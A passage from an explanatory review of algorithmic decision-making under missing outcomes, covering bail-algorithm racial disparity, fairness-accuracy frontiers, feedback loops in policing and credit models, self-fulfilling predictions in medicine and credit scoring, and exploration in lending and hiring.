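| Outcomes without help, before the fix | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Outcomes without help, after the fix | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The fix closed a small gap in the recorded outcomes but created a larger one in the outcomes that matter for deciding whom to help, which hurt the group that had already received less help. Coston and colleagues did not test the fix on their child-welfare data, where the measures were already balanced by race, so the evidence that such fixes can backfire comes only from simulation.

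### Racial disparity in a New York bail algorithm

Arnold and colleagues wanted to know whether an algorithm would recommend release equally often for white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. "Misconduct" meant missing court or being arrested again. For each race, let t be the share of defendants the algorithm would release, μ the share who would commit misconduct if released, and ρ the share to whom both apply. Then the algorithm's release rates are

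among those who would commit misconduct: ρ / μ

among everyone else: (t − ρ) / (1 − μ)

The files show t for each race, but μ and ρ also depend on the defendants whom judges jailed. Only these two averages are missing for each race, so the researchers did not have to work out what each jailed defendant would have done. They estimated the averages from judge assignment, using the extrapolation described earlier separately for each race. To estimate ρ, they counted only misconduct by people the algorithm would also have released.

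They applied the method to 595,186 New York cases heard by 268 judges. The algorithm they tested didn't use race and released 73 percent of defendants, the same share as the judges. The last two rows below are approximate figures calculated from the published averages.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct among defendants whom judges released | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Estimated misconduct if judges released everyone (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
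| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm would release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Algorithm's release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Algorithm's release rate among everyone else | 85% | 83% |

Weighting the last two gaps by the number of defendants in each category gives a disparity of 7.9 percentage points (standard error 0.7), about three quarters of the raw 10.4-point gap in the algorithm's recommendations. Other ways of extending the pattern gave 8.0 and 8.6 points.

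Without the correction, using only defendants whom judges had released, the disparity was 1.2 points lower, a borderline statistically significant difference. Selection bias therefore had little effect on this measure in New York, even though it noticeably changed the estimated misconduct rates. The choice of measure mattered more, because equal opportunity, which compares only people who would not commit misconduct, would not have shown a statistically significant gap at this release rate.

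The same variation between judges can help to build a fairer algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, studied simpler models that add up weighted facts, such as a defendant's earlier convictions. In such a model,

disparity in scores = Σ (racial gap in a fact at equal misconduct potential) × (weight of that fact)

If Black defendants have more convictions than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of past policing, any model that puts positive weight on convictions will tend to score them higher. A conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with equal misconduct potential. The researchers used judge assignment to estimate this racial gap in each input, subtracted it, and fitted the model to the adjusted inputs.

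This removed the disparity and reduced the average squared error by 12.1 percent. The greater accuracy came from correcting for selection, so it doesn't show that fairness adjustments improve accuracy in general. Either model might be unlawful, the conventional one because of its unequal effects and the adjusted one because it explicitly uses race to prevent them.

### Can a better alternative be proved to exist?

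Courts and regulators often ask whether an institution could have used a fairer procedure. American employment law prohibits selection procedures with a disparate impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on a protected group, unless the employer shows they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a procedure is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect.

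One approach is to search among models that predict about equally well. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, did this for COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. COMPAS produced larger disparities between Black and white defendants than any comparably accurate model in their search. They also found a credit-scoring model with smaller disparities than an existing benchmark, but they assumed that selection depended only on recorded information, and a lender could object that the alternative only looks as good because of that assumption.

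*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Liu, Molinari and Velez, offers a way to answer this objection. It describes each algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and the gap between the groups on a chosen measure of fairness. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other algorithm does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. When outcomes are missing, the frontier's position is uncertain, but researchers can sometimes still prove that an algorithm is not on it.

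Suppose a lender's algorithm approves only applicants with strong files, and a lenient officer made the past decisions. Each age group has 1,000 applicants, and the younger group again has more thin files. A mistake is approving someone who would default or refusing someone who would repay.

| Thin files | Older | Younger |
|---|---|---|
| Past loans repaid | 273 | 410 |
| Past loans defaulted | 147 | 220 |
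| Refused, outcome unknown | 80 | 120 |
| Fewest possible mistakes if the lender refuses them all | 273 | 410 |
| Most possible mistakes if the lender approves them all | 227 | 340 |

Approving everyone leads to at least 46 fewer mistakes among older applicants and 70 fewer among younger ones, whatever the missing outcomes are. It also closes the 25-point gap in approval rates, since the existing algorithm approves half of older applicants and a quarter of younger ones.

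The general proof uses the same idea. As in the earlier comparison of the officer with the new rule, missing outcomes matter only where the existing algorithm and the alternative disagree. The worst case for the alternative is that the existing algorithm was right in all those cases, so an analyst can fill in every missing outcome in the existing algorithm's favour. If an alternative still reduces errors in both groups without widening the gap in approval rates, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are. The method also finds the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups.

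This test works only if past decisions revealed enough outcomes. The strict officer approved 100 of 500 thin files, and 80 of those borrowers repaid. Refusing all 500 could produce as few as 80 mistakes, and approving them all could produce as many as 420, so we can't tell which is better. If no alternative passes the test, the existing algorithm is on the frontier for at least one possible set of missing outcomes, but that set may not be the true one.

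The theorem also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer does, so the lender in the example could reply that approving everyone doesn't serve its legitimate interests. Liu, Molinari and Velez are exploring other measures of error and have not yet published an application to real data. Their guarantee assumes that past decisions revealed both good and bad outcomes for every kind of applicant, so it doesn't cover a lender with a fixed cut-off.

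### Unequally recorded outcomes

All these methods assume that observed outcomes are recorded correctly. Rambachan and Roth state this assumption explicitly, but it is doubtful for arrests. In the New York data, more than 70 percent of recorded misconduct involved a new arrest. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, some of the difference in "misconduct potential" reflects policing. The estimate of 7.9 points may then be too low, because it treats that difference as a legitimate reason for unequal recommendations.

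*Access Denied* (2025), a study of algorithm audits, avoids rearrest labels for this reason and compares how often a model predicts reoffending in each group. Like approval rates, that comparison can't separate unequal treatment from real differences in behaviour. For bail, researchers could repeat the analysis using only missed court dates as the outcome. These depend less on where police patrol, but the analysis would not cover new crimes.

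## What happens when an algorithm's decisions produce its next training data?

Lenders usually retrain their models. A lender approves loans, waits to see who defaults, adds those outcomes to its data and fits the model again. The new model then determines whose outcomes the lender will see next. Whether this loop corrects a mistake depends on whether the model overestimated or underestimated an applicant's risk.

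Suppose lenders accept any group with a default rate of up to 30 percent. Version B's lender then wrongly approves thin files, as described earlier, and 200 of the 500 new borrowers default. Retraining on those loans corrects the model's estimate to the true rate of 40 percent, and the lender stops approving thin files. Suppose another lender opened in a town just as a factory closed, and 35 percent of its first borrowers with strong files defaulted, although the usual rate is 10 percent. Based on its model, that lender refuses all later applicants with strong files. It therefore gets no new repayment data to correct the 35 percent estimate, and may turn away good customers for years.

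When the harsher decision reveals the outcome, mistaken trust lasts longer than mistaken suspicion. A tax authority that wrongly suspects a group will audit it and find little, but one that wrongly trusts a group won't audit it, and so won't discover the mistake unless it also audits at random.

In these cases the loop hides outcomes, but a loop can also change them. For example, a low credit score can make borrowing so expensive that the person defaults. Collecting missing outcomes doesn't solve that problem.

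### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to places where past records show the most crime. Its model has one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each neighbourhood. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

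If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols between them is random rather than even, and its distribution depends on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

The result is worse if the crime rates differ even slightly. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 percent of days in neighbourhood A and 11 percent in B. In the long run, the officer goes only to B. In a simplified version, the police divide each year's patrols according to the previous year's records. The ratio of B's patrols to A's then grows by a tenth every year, because B has both more patrols and more crime per patrol. If the split starts even, B gets 72 percent of patrols after ten years and 92 percent after 25.

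Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The one with more crime would have received 56.7 percent of patrols if patrols matched crime, but it eventually received all of them. Giving half the weight to crimes that residents reported made the split less extreme but still wrong, even though the simulation assumed that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

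The proposed repair is to discard some of the records. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in one neighbourhood, the police drop 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in the other. This has the same purpose as inverse-probability weighting but throws away data. In the simulations, the urn and PredPol, a commercial system, then both approached the right split, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The repair assumes that patrols in both areas find crime at its true rate, so it doesn't correct for officers who make arrests more readily in one area.

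### Credit models that seem to improve

*The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025) uses loan data from Taiwan, China and the United States to simulate a bank that retrains its model on its own customers. The bank starts with a random sample. In each later round it draws new applicants, approves those its model expects to repay, and retrains on all its customers so far. The paper compares the bank's model with an "oracle" that also learned the outcomes of refused applicants.

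The bank's measured accuracy fell slightly in most runs, but its measured recall (here, the share of good applicants whom the model would approve) rose well above the oracle's. Recall rose because good applicants whom the model refused never entered the data, so the number of known wrongful refusals stayed the same while the number of customers grew. A manager could easily conclude from these figures that the model was improving.

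*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, tests several methods of reject inference and finds that with retraining, accuracy rises but recall collapses and the model gets worse at screening out defaulters. Recall in this paper seems to mean the share of defaulters the model catches, which would explain why it falls here but rose in the earlier paper. A model that approves nearly everyone finds nearly all the good applicants but hardly any of the bad ones. The different meaning of recall doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the earlier paper and rose in this one, but the use of reject inference may be part of the reason.

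The loan example shows how accuracy can hide poor screening. Only 8.8 percent of version B's borrowers defaulted, so a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right for 91.2 percent of them without identifying any defaulters. The same model would be right for 75 percent of all applicants.

### When applicants change too

Past decisions can also change who applies and with what credit history. In the simulation in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), an applicant's credit score changes by a different amount after a refusal, a repaid loan or a default. A model's own decisions may therefore make it less suitable for new applicants than it was for last year's.

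*Performative prediction* is the study of predictions that alter the population they describe. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in 2020. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the population that results from using it. Retraining means choosing

next model = the model with the smallest average error on D(current model)

A model is *stable* if retraining returns the same model, so the institution has no reason to change it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the population doesn't react too strongly to the model in use. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model by at least a fixed factor. But the proof assumes that the institution observes the outcomes of everyone in D(θ), and a lender doesn't.

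*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines a lender that sees every applicant's file but only the approved applicants' outcomes. The paper gives a small example in which retraining goes badly wrong. Every applicant would repay a loan, but a tenth of them have the value x = 1 on file and the rest have x = −1. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum B. It calculates the score θx, converts this into a probability of repayment, and approves applicants with a score of at least zero.

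With complete outcomes, this crude model fits best at θ = 0, where it predicts a 50 percent chance of repayment for everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its upper limit, B. If B is 5, the model then predicts a 99.3 percent chance of repayment for x = 1 and 0.7 percent for x = −1. The lender now refuses nine tenths of its applicants as near-certain defaulters, although none of them would default, and further retraining doesn't change this. The population in this example doesn't react to the model, so missing outcomes alone can cause the failure. A model with another adjustable parameter could have avoided it, but the example shows that there is no general guarantee against such failures.

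Their repair brings bounds into the training. For each refused applicant, the lender states the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment, and the model minimises an upper limit on its error. This is easy to calculate because the expected error is a straight line in the chance of repayment p:

expected error = (1 − p) × error if the person defaults + p × error if the person repays

A straight line is highest at one end of the range, so only the two ends matter. To find the range, the lender assumes that the chance of repayment changes gradually between similar files. Suppose 80 percent of approved applicants with a certain file repay, and the chance can change by at most 15 points per unit of distance between files. A refused applicant two units away must then have a 50 to 100 percent chance of repaying. As the lender approves different people over time, more refused applicants closely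 match an approved one, and the ranges narrow.

Valdrighi and colleagues proved that this procedure keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable one. The limit is smaller when the lender refuses fewer people or has narrower ranges. They tested the procedure in 400 rounds of simulated lending based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round. The procedure came closer to the stable model than any other method without access to the missing outcomes. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because a fixed cut-off leaves no overlap between accepted and refused applicants.

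The practical gain is harder to judge. When the researchers gave the procedure wrong values for how quickly repayment can change, the distance to the stable model varied from 0.159 to 0.282 but the average loss stayed at 0.336, so being closer to the stable model made no visible difference to the loss in that test. A stable model can also be far from the best one. The procedure also needs a limit on how quickly repayment can change, which a lender with a fixed cut-off can't learn from its approved applicants alone. In one experiment, the researchers estimated this limit from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

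### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

The coma patients described earlier may have died because doctors expected them to die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) showed that the usual accuracy checks can miss this kind of harm, even when every outcome is recorded.

Their example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model to predict six-month survival and keeps treating only the patients most likely to survive. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a low chance of survival and the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The table adds invented numbers to the example, with 100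 patients of each kind and a treatment that does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model now appears to predict survival better. The patients harmed by its use were those it had already ranked least likely to survive, so their deaths widened the gap in survival between them and the higher-ranked patients.

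A helpful model, by contrast, can appear less accurate once doctors act on its predictions. Suppose that, without treatment, 10 of 100 low-risk patients and 30 of 100 high-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors use a model to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital might then withdraw a useful model, as with the laboratory-test alerts described earlier.

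The radiotherapy model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model whose probabilities are right both before and after its introduction has made no difference to outcomes. Either it left treatment unchanged, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. A mismatch between predictions and outcomes is therefore a sign that something changed, but it doesn't show whether patients benefited, and it may have causes other than the model. Retraining would remove this sign, because a model fitted to the new data would predict 20 percent, the hospital would go on withholding treatment, and the prediction would keep coming true.

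These proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The practical advice that hospitals should monitor treatment and patient outcomes as well as accuracy applies more widely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomises which caregivers have access to the model.

There is evidence that credit scores can be self-fulfilling. When someone shops around for a loan, American scoring rules can count several lenders' credit checks as one if they fall within 14 days. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) compares people whose checks fell just inside and just outside this window. An extra counted check lowered the score by five points on average without changing anything in the person's credit report. It raised default over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points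 among people with earlier negative marks, but had no effect on default among those with clean records. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default among people with negative marks is self-fulfilling.

They also show that a scoring company's incentives depend on the accuracy measure. A company that wants its forecasts to be right would try to limit the defaults its scores cause. If it instead wants to separate defaulters from everyone else, those defaults improve its measured accuracy, just as the extra deaths raised the radiotherapy model's AUC.

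When decisions change how people respond, repeated retraining can turn that effect into a lasting prediction error. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a 2025 simulation of a recommendation system in which a positive decision raised the chance of the predicted response by 20 percent and a negative one lowered it by 20 percent. The model began without bias, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions had settled roughly 0.2 above people's true interest in one group and 0.2 below it in the other.

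### Approving doubtful cases in order to learn

When the loop only hides outcomes, a lender can break it by approving some people it would otherwise refuse, which is called *exploration*. A one-off lottery, like the 50 loans described earlier, is a simple form. A lender that makes decisions every day also has to decide when to explore and when to stop.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, found that the best policy starts out lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single group of applicants with identical files. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $30 and a default costs it $70, so it breaks even if 70 percent repay. It has made three loans to people who recently moved to the country, and two of them repaid. Its best estimate is 67 percent, slightly too low, and it expects to lose $3.33 on the next loan:

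(2/3) × 30 − (1/3) × 70 = −3.33

But the lender also learns from that loan. If the borrower repays, the estimate rises to three out of four, and the lender can expect to earn $5 on each later loan to this group. If the borrower defaults, the estimate falls to one half, and the lender can stop without losing any more. With ten later applicants, the chance to continue is worth (2/3) × 10 × 5 = $33, ten times the expected loss, so the lender should make the loan.

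Now suppose the lender has made 30 such loans and 20 were repaid. The estimate is again 67 percent, but one more repayment would raise it only to 68 percent, and it would take four in a row to raise it above 70. Another loan costs as much as before, but the lender learns much less from it, so refusing may now be the better choice.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, sets out the full calculation. Let n be the number of outcomes seen so far, p the share repaid and c the break-even share. If a lender measures profit so that a repaid loan earns 1 − c and a default loses c, the value of continuing to serve the group is

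V(n, p) = the larger of 0 and p − c + γ × [p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)]

The zero is the value of refusing. The term p − c is the expected profit on the next loan, and γ, which is below 1, discounts later profits. V increases more and more steeply with p because the lender keeps the gains from good news and can avoid further losses after bad news. The lender therefore benefits when the next outcome could change the estimate a lot, which is most likely when n is small. The lowest acceptable p starts below c and approaches c as n grows.

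Once this policy refuses the group, the lender never resumes lending, because it sees no new outcomes that could change its estimate. A few unlucky defaults at the start can permanently shut out a good group, even though the lender follows the policy that maximizes its discounted profit. If the lender instead weights distant future profits the same as today's, Wei proves that it should always keep some chance of approval.

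When applicants' files differ, the method in the 2021 paper runs a separate policy for each kind of file. If there are too many kinds, it uses a model's predictions and uncertainty instead. The paper reports that the method did better than the alternatives on simulated and real data, and that it needs no tuning when the number of kinds is limited.

Hiring has a similar problem, since a firm learns little about people it never interviews. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) used records of applications for professional jobs at a large American company. It compared an ordinary model, which picked the applicants most likely to be hired after an interview, with one that added a bonus for applicants whose prospects were uncertain. Both models chose people who were more likely to be hired than those chosen by the company's own screeners. Compared with the screeners, the ordinary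 model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the model with the bonus selected a more diverse group. Because the comparison used past data, the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to applicants the company never interviewed. Being hired also depends on the interviewers' opinions and isn't the same as doing the job well.

Exploration can also make measures of fairness more reliable. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* considers a lender that fills in refused applicants' outcomes with predictions and then compares the share of good applicants in two groups. The result is

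measured gap = true gap + (refusal rate × prediction error in one group) − (refusal rate × prediction error in the other)

Suppose the model understates refused applicants' chance of repaying by 10 points in both groups, and the lender refuses 70 percent of younger applicants and 40 percent of older ones. The younger group will then look 3 points worse relative to the older group than it is, because more of its applicants were refused. A system trained to reduce the measured gap could do so by changing whom it refuses, without reducing the true gap. The paper's algorithm therefore also limits this distortion, which leads it to approve a wider range of people and improves its predictions. In partly simulated settings, it performed about as well as a system that had data on every outcome.

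### Who pays for the experiment?

One objection to exploration is that the people in the experiment bear much of the burden, while later applicants and the lender get most of the benefit. Scarone and Baeza-Yates report in *The Illusion of Improvement* that approving 2 to 5 percent of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. For version B's lender, that means 10 to 25 loans, with about 4 to 10 defaults. Judging by its borrowers, the lender would expect 17 percent of the refused applicants to default, but the true figure is 41 percent. With 25 loans, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the lender would probably notice the gap, but with 10 loans it could easily miss it.

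Ten defaults may cost a bank almost nothing, but each can do lasting damage to the borrower. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that the resulting drop in credit score could itself lead to further defaults. Wei's calculation includes such harm only if the lender raises its break-even point to allow for it.

Refusing people also does harm, though it is less visible. Of the 500 applicants the officer refused, 294 would have repaid, and without exploration the lender will refuse similar people next year. The objection to exploration is therefore fairly weak for small loans, especially if the lender absorbs the loss and doesn't report the default to a credit bureau. The applicants also asked for the money. The case for exploration is much weaker where it means searches or patrols that nobody requested, or where a released defendant might hurt someone else. In the radiotherapy example, learning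 would mean randomly treating some patients and not others, which a hospital should do only in a trial that patients have agreed to join.

Lenders can reduce the harm by limiting exploratory approvals to applicants just below the cut-off, where defaults are less common. They would then learn little about the applicants furthest from approval, for whom they already have the least data.
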